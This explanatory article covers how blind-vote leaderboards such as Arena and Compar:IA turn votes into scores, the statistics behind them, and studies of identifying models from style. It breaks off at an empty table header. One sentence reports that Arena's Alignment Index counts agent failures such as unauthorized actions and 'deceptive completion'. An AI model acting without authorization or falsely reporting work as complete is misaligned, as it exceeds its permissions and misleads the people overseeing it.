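# What blind votes between language models show about how the models behave

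## How a blind vote becomes a score

Blind-vote platforms are public websites where people compare answers from two large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) without knowing which models wrote them. Visitors vote for the answer they prefer, and the platform turns the votes into a ranking. The largest is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its current name in January 2026. The French government runs a similar platform, Compar:IA, which people use mostly in French.

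Developers widely cite Arena scores. A score directly measures how often people preferred a model's answers to another model's, though readers can easily mistake it for a measure of capability. Researchers have still used the votes, and the answers behind them, to study style, accuracy, flattery, safety and even the shared origins of models. Whether their conclusions hold depends a good deal on how the votes are collected and on the assumptions used to calculate the scores.

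### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. A visitor types a prompt, and answers from two models appear side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The platform chooses the two models, not the visitor, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of how voters' standards change over time. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models and then clicks one of four buttons: one for each model, one for a tie and one for rejecting both answers as bad. Arena shows the models' names after the vote. A vote for either model is called a decisive vote, while the other two buttons produce no winner.

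The design comes from the platform's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). Chiang and colleagues reasoned that a large crowd of strangers was unlikely to share a grading scale, so they asked each voter only which of two answers was better. They also let visitors write any prompt they liked. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users on more than 50 models, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Conversations were short, averaging 1.3 turns, with answers of about 270 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Sorting the prompts by topic produced 600 clusters, and the largest held only 1% of the prompts.

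A vote is no longer blind if a model mentions its own name, so Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations that contained the names of models or companies. Arena still screens votes for such leaks, and since September 2025 it has also removed the votes of users whose voting looks statistically arbitrary. Visitors can also choose two models by name and compare them, but those votes do not count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

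In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its "direct chats", in which a visitor talks to one chosen model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. Since 12 May the resulting votes have counted towards the scores, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Arena discards the cases where the visitor skips the vote, so every vote from this source is decisive. The prompts are longer and harder on average, and more of them involve coding. Voters in these battles favoured the left-hand answer. They also favoured a model from the same company as the one they had been talking to, perhaps because that model's answers fitted better with what was already on the page. Arena now estimates the size of both biases together with the scores, so that they do not distort the scores.

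Each battle produces a vote and two answers, and researchers can study either. The vote is one row in a table, with two model names and an outcome. Researchers can count bullet points in the answers, check facts or look for a model's habitual phrases. More recently, Arena has added records of longer sessions in which a model works as an agent, running commands and handling files for a user over many steps. In June 2026 it opened a leaderboard that scores these sessions by signals like retries, file downloads and how well the model takes correction. In October it added an Alignment Index based on failures such as unauthorized actions and "deceptive completion".

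Outsiders can see only part of the data. Votes are the easiest to get. Arena has released samples, including one of roughly 140,000 battles that serves as the worked example for *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source software for computing the leaderboard. Arena's position on releasing answer texts is less clear. It promises conversations in public research datasets in its FAQ, but further down it rules out full conversation logs and offers prompts, voting outcomes and model pairings. Chiang and colleagues mention an earlier release, LMSYS-Chat-1M, that contained conversations but no votes. For agent sessions, Arena announced in the autumn of 2026 that it would add recalculated scores for some signals to its public datasets, but these scores provide much less information than the sessions themselves.

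### One number per model

Say that model A has won 640 of its 1,000 decisive votes against model B. Its odds of winning are 640 to 360, or 1.78 to 1. The natural logarithm of those odds, the log-odds, is 0.58, and an even contest has log-odds of 0. The Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from two statisticians who published it in 1952, gives every competitor a single number ξ and assumes that the log-odds of any contest equal the difference between the two competitors' numbers:

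$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

The fitting procedure looks for the set of numbers that makes the votes actually cast as probable as possible. Only differences matter. Adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, so Chiang and colleagues simply fix one model at zero. (They had earlier reported Elo ratings, the chess system that adjusts two players' numbers after each game, and switched because the Bradley–Terry numbers are better suited to statistical estimation.) For display Arena keeps the look of a chess rating. It stretches the scale so that 400 points stand for tenfold odds, and with a gap of d points the formula becomes:

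$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A gap of 100 points gives 0.64, so the higher model should win 64% of decisive votes. At 400 points it should win 91%.

Because each model has only one score, the formula predicts a result for every pair of models, including pairs that were never compared. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, then A scores 100 points above B and 200 above C, and the formula gives A 76% of the votes against C. This follows from what we'll call the product rule, which says that odds multiply along a chain of models. A 64% chance is odds of 1.78 to 1, and 1.78 times 1.78 is 3.16, so A's odds against C are 3.16 to 1, or a 76% chance. These predictions make a leaderboard of several hundred models feasible. Arena's text leaderboard lists 427 models, which form 90,951 possible pairs, and the basic model describes all of them with 426 free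 numbers.

Voters may not follow this rule. It doesn't allow for a model that does unusually well against one particular rival, and it can fail, notably between versions of the same model. Chiang and colleagues knew the rule might be wrong, and they chose error estimates (sandwich standard errors) that remain valid if it is. The estimates are valid only as a measure of how precisely the votes determine the best-fitting scores. The published margins don't measure how well those scores predict the votes on a given pair of models.

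The rating formula allows only two outcomes, so ties need a rule. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Arena's method to fit ratings for its own small blind-vote site, counting a win as 1, a loss as 0, and both "tie" and "both are bad" as one half. This slightly changes what the points mean. In the first round of the experiment, 288 of 1,291 accepted votes (22%) had no winner. If that share held for two models 100 points apart, the stronger one would need to win about 68% of the decisive votes to average 64% with half-points included.

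The half-point rule also loses information, since a tie between two excellent answers enters the fit exactly as a tie between two useless ones does. Because of this and the floating zero, a score doesn't show whether a model's answers are good in absolute terms, and the leaderboard would stay the same if every model got worse by the same amount.

### Seven points at the top

On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) was based on 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, and its Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520. That seven-point gap corresponds to a 51% win rate for Carbon. The table compares the leader with a few lower-ranked models, using the formula above to calculate win rates. The words in brackets are settings for how much effort a model puts in before it answers.

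| Opponent of Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Score | Gap | Expected share for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1,520 | 7 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,507 | 20 | 53% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (xHigh) | 1,493 | 34 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 91 | 63% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 222 | 78% |

Muse Spark 1.2 is in fifteenth place, yet voters should prefer it to the leader 45 times in 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Arena advertises as solid performance at a hundredth of the price, should win more than a third of its battles. These figures assume answers of similar length and formatting, because the default leaderboard corrects for those differences with a method called style control. The first-place model can therefore lose almost half its battles against the runner-up, and headlines about which model "took the lead" are usually about a difference too small for any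 individual user to notice.

Establishing such a difference also takes many votes. Distinguishing a true 51% win rate from an even 50%, with the usual 95% confidence, would take more than nine thousand decisive votes between the two models alone. Arena needs fewer direct matchups because its fit also uses each model's results against all the others, but the scores still have a margin of error, which is often larger than the gap between the models. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest in Chinese, reproduced the early September leaderboard with its margins of error. Claude Opus 4.6 (High) scored 1,505 ± 4 after 72,099 votes, and Claude Fable 5.1 (Max), a newcomer, scored 1,504 ± 11 after 2,906.

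Arena uses these intervals to calculate a rank spread, which runs from a model's best possible rank to its worst. Arena defines the best as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own, and the worst as one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. The newcomer's interval ran from 1,493 to 1,515. No model in the digest had an interval entirely above 1,515, so the newcomer's best rank was first. Ten other models in the digest had intervals that reached above 1,493, so its worst rank was eleventh or lower. It was listed third. Models whose rank spreads overlap count as tied, though Arena still lists a separate rank for each.

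Splitting the votes into smaller groups quickly widens the margins of error. On the French-language board in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the leading model in December 2025 had 1,518 ± 33 points from 377 votes, and its rank spread was 1 to 23. Any study of a single language, topic or pair of models has the same problem, even on a platform with millions of votes.

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in which votes were sampled, but not for careless voting, which Chiang and colleagues tested separately. They gave Berkeley graduate students, who served as experts, 160 random battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, and between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The students judged blind, checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. The crowd agreed with an individual expert 73% to 83% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other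 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues took this as a sign that the crowd's votes were of decent quality, which seems fair.

In the same test, the crowd gave GPT-4-Turbo an 81% win rate against Llama-2-13B, while the two experts gave it 89% and 87%. On the points scale, that is a gap of about 250 from the crowd and 330 to 370 from the experts. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the crowd's extra disagreement with the experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Such voting errors shrink the measured gap between strong and weak models, so a small gap on the leaderboard may partly reflect inattentive voting. Because the test paired a strong model with clearly weaker ones, it provides little evidence that votes are reliable in today's near-even contests at the top, where voters would have to catch subtler mistakes.

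### Which models meet, and who asks

Chiang and colleagues favoured the pairs of models for which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most, because drawing pairs purely at random wastes votes on contests whose outcome is easy to guess. In a simulation, this cut the number of votes needed for a given precision from 6,800 to 4,400 for the pairwise win rates, but only from 17,200 to 16,400 for the scores themselves.

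Arena's current rules, described in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), are not designed only for efficiency. Public models normally have an equal chance of appearing, but Arena shows new and leading ones more often. LMArena has said this is to collect data on new models quickly and because visitors want to try the best ones. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed on the leaderboard. Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles are between public models only. The other battles, up to 80%, may include an unreleased model that its developer is testing under a code name.

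The fit weights each vote to stop this uneven exposure from distorting the scores. In the founding paper's version, the weight is the inverse of the chance that the platform would draw that pair, so each vote on a pair drawn twice as often counts half as much. Arena states that its scores therefore stay unbiased however it sets the sampling, which is right in a narrow sense. If the product rule held exactly, the choice of opponents would affect only the precision of a score. Where the rule fails, a model's score depends on which opponents it faced, and the weighting is meant to produce an average that counts all pairs equally.

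Weighting the votes cannot correct for who visits the site or what they ask. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models, and they warned that prompts typed into a chat page may not resemble professional or specialized use. They also acknowledged that the study measured helpfulness and overlooked safety.

### From Berkeley project to ratings business

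Arena began within LMSYS, a collaboration of researchers from UC Berkeley, Stanford, UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi. Chiang and colleagues date the first data to April 2023, while *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study critical of the rankings, puts the launch in May. Berkeley researchers later ran it as a separate project called LMArena. In March 2024 the team started evaluating models for their developers, both before and after release, and in 2025 it turned the project into a company with $100 million in seed funding.

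Arena makes its money from AI Evaluations, a service it launched in September 2025. Laboratories and other businesses pay for detailed analyses of how their models perform with Arena's users. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that annualized revenue had reached $100 million by late June 2026, more than three times the December level. Arena's chief executive acknowledged that this income depends on how much customers use the service and does not recur automatically. In January, Reuters reported that Arena had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. By October, it had raised another $200 million in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, and its valuation had risen to $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

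So the laboratories whose models Arena ranks are also its customers. Arena gives them data as well as analyses. When a developer tests an unreleased model, Arena shares conversations from the test to help improve it, and the developer may test several private variants before releasing one. Arena responds to concerns about favoritism by saying that it treats all models alike, and that anyone can audit the leaderboard because the ranking code and part of the data are public. The code, which LMArena published after an older public version had gone unmaintained, is a safeguard because outsiders can run it to check that a given set of votes produces a given set of scores. But Arena releases only a fraction of its votes, and running the code on that fraction cannot establish that the unreleased votes would give the same ranking.

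## Telling models apart by their answers: Llama 3 and the unnamed test models

Meta released Llama 3 70B in April 2024 as an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run. Within three weeks it had been in more than 50,000 battles on Arena and had risen to the top of the English-language leaderboard, level with the leading proprietary models of the day, GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. A score doesn't show why voters liked a model, so the platform's own team analyzed the battles and published the results in LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024).

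### Where Llama 3 won its votes

LMSYS looked at Llama's battles against five top-ranked models: Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and three versions of GPT-4. Llama's share of the decisive votes ranged from 47.7% against GPT-4-Turbo to 51.3% against Claude 3 Opus. With 349 to 1,620 decisive votes per opponent, none of the five results differs reliably from an even split.

When LMSYS separated the prompts by type, the results were much less even. It used Llama 3 to sort the prompts by topic, and found that the model won most often on open-ended tasks like brainstorming and writing, and least often on closed ones like mathematics and translation. LMSYS also had GPT-4-Turbo check each prompt against seven criteria for difficulty, such as needing domain knowledge, several steps of reasoning or technical accuracy. Llama 3's win rate was 50% or more on prompts that met few of the criteria, and fell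 to the low 40s on prompts that met many.

LMSYS concluded that Llama did worse as prompts got harder. This is true on the scale it used, but one of the scale's seven criteria is creativity, and Llama did best on open-ended creative prompts, winning around 60% of the time. LMSYS also fitted a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data by whichever criterion best separates wins from losses. The tree split first on whether the prompt asked for a specific output, such as the solution to an equation, rather than something open-ended, such as the first chapter of a novel. So the openness of a prompt seems to have mattered more than its difficulty. Llama's rank therefore depended on what visitors asked, and it would have been lower if they had asked for more mathematics.

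LMSYS checked two simpler possible explanations. The first was that visitors kept pasting in the same few prompts, and that those prompts suited Llama. About 9% of the prompts were duplicates, but removing them changed Llama's win rate by at most 0.6 points against four of the opponents and by 1.4 points against the fifth, an older GPT-4 version with only about 300 decisive votes left. The second was that a few enthusiasts cast a large share of the votes. The most active voter in the week LMSYS examined voted in 65 of Llama's battles, but the median voter voted in one. Giving every voter equal weight moved Llama's win rate against all opponents from 54.1% to 54.3%.

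LMSYS also examined the tone of Llama's answers. It counted an answer as excited if it contained an exclamation mark, and asked GPT-3.5 to rate how positive, friendly and conversational each answer was on a scale of 1 to 5. Llama generally scored higher than its opponents on all four traits. The traits were also more common in the battles Llama won than in those it lost, but the difference was small, especially for positivity and friendliness, and LMSYS drew no firm conclusion from it. The difference is also hard to interpret because tone depends partly on topic. A request for a children's story tends to get a cheerful answer, and Llama was good at stories, so its cheerful answers would have won more often even if no voter cared about cheerfulness.

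### Turning impressions into measurements

LMSYS chose its four traits in advance. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, built a system that looks for the traits itself. (Lisa Dunlap also co-wrote the LMSYS analysis.) They define a "vibe" as an axis along which two texts can differ in a way that people can perceive, such as formal to friendly. They ran the system on battles between Llama 3 70B and either GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, and it works as follows:

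1. GPT-4o reads 20 random battles, five at a time, and proposes axes on which the models' answers differ, describing the low and high end of each. It then merges the axes that overlap.
2. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, compare the answers in every battle on each axis. The score is 1 if Llama's answer is higher, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the answers are level or the axis doesn't apply. Each judge sees each pair twice, in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as 0.
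3. The system drops any axis on which the judges barely agree, and any axis that hardly separates the models.
4. It uses the remaining axes to fit two formulas, one to predict which answer is Llama's and one to predict which answer won the vote. Both are logistic regressions, in which a weighted sum of the trait scores gives the log-odds.
5. It collects the battles in which the formula for identifying Llama got the answer wrong, and asks GPT-4o for new axes that might separate those. Then it repeats the process, in this case for three rounds in total.

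The test of how well an axis separates the models is an average over all the battles. If ν is the score on one axis for a prompt p and the answers o from models A and B, and D is the set of battles, then:

$$\text{separability}(\nu) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} \nu(p, o_A^p, o_B^p)$$

If Llama's answer is friendlier in 50% of battles, less friendly in 20%, and equally friendly in the rest, the separability of friendliness is 0.3, well above the cut-off of 0.05. Dunlap and colleagues measured agreement between the judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. They dropped axes with a kappa below 0.2.

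The system found that Llama's answers were more enthusiastic and funnier than its rivals', with more examples, more bold and italic type and fewer remarks about ethics. They also used "I", "we" and "you" three times as often. Humour, typographic emphasis and a lack of moralizing were correlated with winning the vote. The judges agreed moderately about most of these traits, with a kappa of 0.64 for typographic emphasis, but only 0.32 for personal pronouns. Pronouns can be counted, so some of the disagreement must come from careless judging by the models rather than from vague traits.

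### Good at naming the model, poor at predicting the vote

Dunlap and colleagues then tried both formulas on battles the system had not seen (839 in the full set). For comparison, they asked GPT-4o to write a generic list of ten ways language models differ, without showing it any battles.

| Traits used | Battles | Identifies Llama's answer | Predicts the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeCheck, one round | All | 68.7% | 60.0% |
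| VibeCheck, three rounds | All | 80.3% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o's generic list | All | 72.1% | 61.1% |
| VibeCheck, three rounds | Science, maths and coding | 68.7% | 57.3% |
| VibeCheck, three rounds | Writing and chat | 77.2% | 62.0% |

Llama won half of the battles in the full set, so guessing would score 50% in either column. After three rounds, style identified the model about 80% of the time but predicted the winner only about 60% of the time. (The paper's abstract rounds the vote figure up to 61%.) The two extra rounds of searching improved identification by almost 12 points but did not improve vote prediction. The extra traits helped to distinguish Llama from GPT-4 and Claude, but apparently voters didn't care about them. The generic list predicted votes about as well as the tailored traits did. With 839 battles, the margin of error is around 3 points, so the three vote-prediction figures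 for the full set are indistinguishable.

Traits can identify a model well yet explain little of its success, because a trait helps to predict votes only if it varies from one Llama answer to the next. If every Llama answer began with an exclamation and no rival's answer did, the exclamation would identify Llama perfectly. But someone who always bet on the answer with the exclamation would be right only half the time, because Llama won half its battles.

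This also means that the 60% is not an upper limit on how much style matters. Even if voters did enjoy the exclamations, and Llama would have won only 45% of its battles without them, the formula couldn't detect the effect, because there would be no Llama answers without exclamations to compare.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the vote formula. Each new round is a search for traits that would correct mistakes about the model's identity, not about the vote. Dunlap and colleagues assumed that the traits GPT-4o proposed would matter to users. Votes are also noisy, whereas there is no doubt about whether an answer came from Llama. In the founding paper's expert test, voters and experts sometimes disagreed even about clearly mismatched models. No method could predict such votes perfectly, so 60% is better than it looks next to 80%, though it still leaves most of the predictable part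 unexplained.

Topic probably explains some of the missing part. In Dunlap's doctoral dissertation, *So What's the Vibe?* (2026), answers with more detail, humour and expressive emotion tended to win votes on writing prompts and lose them on scientific and technical ones, where logical rigour counted for more. A formula fitted to all the prompts together averages these opposite effects, so they partly cancel out. The dissertation's abstract calls users' preference signals "noisy and hard to decompose", which seems right.

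Another part is probably correctness, which VibeCheck handles badly. Dunlap and colleagues tested the method on an older collection of answers by people and by ChatGPT, for which 200 human annotators had already described the differences. VibeCheck found most of what the annotators had found, but missed that ChatGPT sometimes fabricated facts. In another example, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two answers about the direction a parabola opens was more technically accurate, and picked Llama's wrong answer over GPT-4's right one. Dunlap and colleagues also warn that an accurate answer may seem more engaging because it is clear, so voters who reward accuracy may appear to reward engagement.

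In a separate experiment on mathematics problems, the traits predicted votes no better than knowing which model wrote each solution. Dunlap and colleagues took problems that both GPT-4o and a larger Llama model had solved correctly, and had AI judges, not people, choose the better solution. The traits identified the model 97% of the time and predicted the judges' choice 73% of the time. But the judges preferred GPT-4o in 76% of cases, so using the traits only to identify GPT-4o, and then always predicting that it would win, would be right about 74% of the time. The Arena test is more useful here because Llama won half its battles, so knowing its identity gave no advantage.

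### Guesses about unnamed models

Arena's visitors have also tried to identify models that developers tested under code names. In late April 2024, a model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on the site without documentation or a named developer. The software developer Simon Willison tried it the same day and reported in *My notes on gpt2-chatbot* (2024) that its answers were comparable to GPT-4 Turbo's and sometimes better. It also seemed to know more, making up less and giving more specific details when he asked about himself or about speakers at past DjangoCon programming conferences. The Decoder's *Is OpenAI testing GPT-4.5?* quoted a Stanford researcher who considered it at least at GPT-4's level. In the OpenAI forum thread *Mystery model popped up on lmsys gpt2-chatbot*, one user reported that many people were calling it GPT-4.5, and another noticed that it made a coding error similar to one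 of GPT-4-Turbo's.

They had guessed the right developer. On 8 May, Willison (2024) reported in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI* that an error message had exposed details of OpenAI's systems. The message confirmed the developer but not that the model was GPT-4.5. Most of the evidence here was about the model's knowledge and ability, although people often describe such guesses as recognizing a model's style. The shared coding error came closest to a trait that could identify the model.

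Users were worse at identifying Hunter Alpha, which appeared in March 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models (and not a blind-vote site). Many suspected it was DeepSeek's long-awaited V4. The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4 is revealed to be from Xiaomi*, a Reuters story, gives the reasons. The model's answers described it as Chinese and gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same date that DeepSeek's chatbot gave. Its advertised size of a trillion parameters and its million-token context window (the amount of text it could handle at once) resembled what Chinese media expected of V4. A week later, the phone and car maker Xiaomi said the model was an early build of its MiMo-V2-Pro.

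Those clues also had little to do with style, and each fitted other Chinese developers as well as it fitted DeepSeek. DeepSeek stood out only because people were waiting for its next model.

### How well software can name a model

Software does far better than this if it has been trained on answers from the same models. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into labelled groups, on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model from a single answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

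This proviso matters because the classifier could only choose among the models it had seen, much as Hunter Alpha's users chose among the developers they had in mind. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training and then gave the classifier Grok's answers, it labelled 82.8% of them as ChatGPT's. A new model under a code name would also be missing from the training, so the 97.1% figure is weak evidence of how well anyone could identify one.

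To find out what gives a model away, Sun and colleagues altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version:

| What remains of the answers | Accuracy (five models) |
|---|---|
| Full text | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, no punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
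| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Word choice alone therefore retains most of the signal that identifies each model. ChatGPT tended to use "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". But the classifier still did well after paraphrasing and translation replaced many of those words, so the models' answers must also have differed in content.

These results help to explain why differences that identify a model don't necessarily affect which answer voters prefer. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" noticeably less often than the other models. That helps a classifier identify Claude, but it is hard to imagine a voter preferring an answer because it has fewer instances of "the". VibeCheck was limited to traits that a person could perceive and describe, while the classifier could use any pattern in the text and told ChatGPT from Claude 99.3% of the time.

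A model's fingerprint can also come from the text it was trained to imitate. Sun and colleagues took the base versions of a Llama and a Gemma model, before any training as chat assistants, and trained both on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could then tell the two apart only 59.8% of the time, down from 96.5%. So a model may resemble ChatGPT only because its developer trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it harder to infer from models' writing how they are related.

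The main experiment used largely synthetic prompts, but the result also held for real ones. In a test with four smaller open-weight models, a classifier trained on answers to the synthetic prompts identified the model correctly 89.9% of the time on prompts from LMSYS's own users. These studies did not measure how often human voters recognize a model, and voters have not studied 10,000 labelled answers from each one. But a voter who does recognize a model is no longer judging blind, so the vote is weaker evidence of the answer's quality.

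### Close relatives

Identification gets much harder when the candidates are related. Sun and colleagues' classifier was right 59.8% of the time when choosing among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, where guessing would give 25%. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. With 799 prompts and a simple classifier, it identified the right model among eight from different families 81.4% of the time, where guessing would give 12.5%. That is lower than the figure in the 2025 study, but the newer study had more candidates and much less text to learn from, so the difference doesn't show that models have become more alike.

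Comparisons between two models at a time are easier to read, because guessing always gives 50%.

| Pair | Relation | Accuracy | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Different developers | 99.3% | Sun and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 14B and 72B | Two sizes | 85.5% | Sun and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 14B and 32B | Two sizes | 63.1% | Sun and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | Two generations | 72.1% | Modarres and colleagues |
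| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | Two versions, same size | 66.4% | Modarres and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Two sizes | 61.4% | Modarres and colleagues |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and Minitron 8B | Teacher and student | 99.6% | Modarres and colleagues |

Among the Llama models, a change of generation was often easier to detect than a change of size within a generation. Minitron 8B, in the last row, is a distilled model, a smaller "student" derived from a larger "teacher". Surprisingly, the classifier almost never confused it with its teacher. For two other teacher–student pairs, accuracy was lower, at 75% and 78%. So models are often hard to tell apart when one is derived from the other, but not always.

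Modarres and colleagues also made a series of small changes to two base models by training them further on mathematics and applying that training at strengths from 5% to 100%. The greater the strength, the easier it was to tell the adapted model from the original. Versions of the Llama model at neighbouring strengths were almost indistinguishable, while those of the Qwen model differed slightly more.

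How easily a model can be identified also depends on the prompt. Modarres and colleagues trained the classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth, which they had divided by task. Among the eight unrelated models, it was right 95.3% of the time on requests for arguments or advice and 87.8% on creative writing, but only 35.9% when the models had to rewrite a given text. A rewriting task fixes most of the content in advance and leaves little room for a model's habits. The Llama 3 battles fit this pattern, since VibeCheck identified Llama more often on writing and chat than on technical prompts. In the same data, Llama also won more often on writing and chat prompts (57% of battles) than on technical ones (44%). We can't tell from the votes alone whether any voters recognized Llama and favoured it for that reason.

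## Formatting, length and vocabulary in the French votes

VibeCheck linked some easily counted traits, such as bold type, to winning votes. Arena and Compar:IA use counts like these to correct their scores, a method called style control. Its inventors hoped it would make a score "more reflective of the model's intrinsic ability", and a study of Compar:IA's French votes has since tested that idea.

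### Style as an extra term in the fit

Style control adds differences between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_k z_k)}}$$

Each z measures how much the answers differ in one respect, such as length. Each γ is the weight of that difference, and the fitting procedure estimates the weights and the scores together from the votes.

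LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method on Arena with four features: an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between two answers by their total, because 20 extra tokens matter more when the shorter answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500. It then rescaled the result so that a z of 1 is one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical difference.

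A coefficient γ is therefore the change in the log-odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation in that feature, when the models and the other features stay the same. LMSYS estimated 0.249 for length. If two models have equal scores and one answer is longer by one standard deviation, the longer answer's odds of winning are e^0.249, or 1.28 to 1, which is a 56% chance. A 43-point lead on the leaderboard gives the same advantage.

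The other three coefficients were tiny, at 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. But when LMSYS left length out of the fit, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so a fit without length attributes some of the advantage of length to lists.

The correction lowers the scores of models that usually write long, heavily formatted answers, because the fit now attributes some of their wins to style. GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth to eleventh, and Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth. Claude 3 Opus, which wrote more plainly, rose from sixteenth to tenth overall and from fourteenth to seventh on hard prompts.

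This step assumes that a model's usual style affects votes in the same way as its departures from that style. Each model's score already absorbs the average effect of its habits, so the fit has to estimate γ from battles in which the gap in style was larger or smaller than usual for the models involved. It then applies that γ to their usual gap as well. If models write their longest answers when they have the most to contribute, and win for that reason, the coefficient for length will be larger than the effect of length alone, and the correction will lower every long-winded model's score too much.

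Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the coefficients had stayed fairly stable over time, but they don't apply to every kind of task. In August 2025 Arena switched its leaderboard for models with web search back to the ordinary fit because style had different effects there. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. Arena acknowledged that positive answers might also be better ones, in which case the fit would attribute the effect of quality to sentiment.

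Other blind-vote sites have also found that longer answers tend to win. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a platform run by a data company, where an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time and an answer 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. In the RSI Arena experiment, in which AI agents trained the competing models, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Huang and colleagues estimated style coefficients separately for each of the experiment's two rounds, using LMSYS's definitions:

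| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round (95% interval) | RSI Arena, second round (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.394 (0.24 to 0.56) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.222 (0.07 to 0.37) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.117 (−0.02 to 0.25) |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.007 (−0.16 to 0.16) |

Lists seem to have mattered more on this site than on Arena. Bold text was clearly associated with winning in one round but not in the next. The two fits used only 795 and 1,096 votes, so chance could explain the change.

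### What went with winning on Compar:IA

The French data are far larger. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed 137,293 decisive French-language votes that Compar:IA released in July 2026. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA, and the other two are at Université Paris Dauphine-PSL. The study found no evidence that style control works, though Compar:IA would have reason to welcome such evidence because its leaderboard uses the method by default.

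Visitors to Compar:IA can keep talking to the models after they vote, and did so in 11% of these battles. Zilinskas and colleagues cut each conversation off at the vote to measure only text the voter could have seen before voting. They also removed any hidden reasoning stored with the answers. The main formatting analysis covers 137,113 battles among 116 models, each with at least 100 battles. A fuller analysis covers the 127,092 battles for which every measurement was available.

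The fuller analysis adds length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety. A simple measure of variety is the number of different words divided by the total, but this ratio falls as a text gets longer because common words recur. Zilinskas and colleagues instead calculated the ratio within a moving window of 50 words, which made it almost unrelated to length.

Each coefficient is a percentage change in the odds of winning. For bold text, the change was +19% in the joint fit of the formatting features. That turns even odds into 1.19 to 1, so the answer with more bold text would win about 54% of the time instead of 50%. The table shows how the estimates changed as more features were added to the fit. The last column converts the final estimate into a win rate for two otherwise evenly matched answers.

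| One standard deviation more of | Alone | With the other formatting features | With all features | Win rate, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
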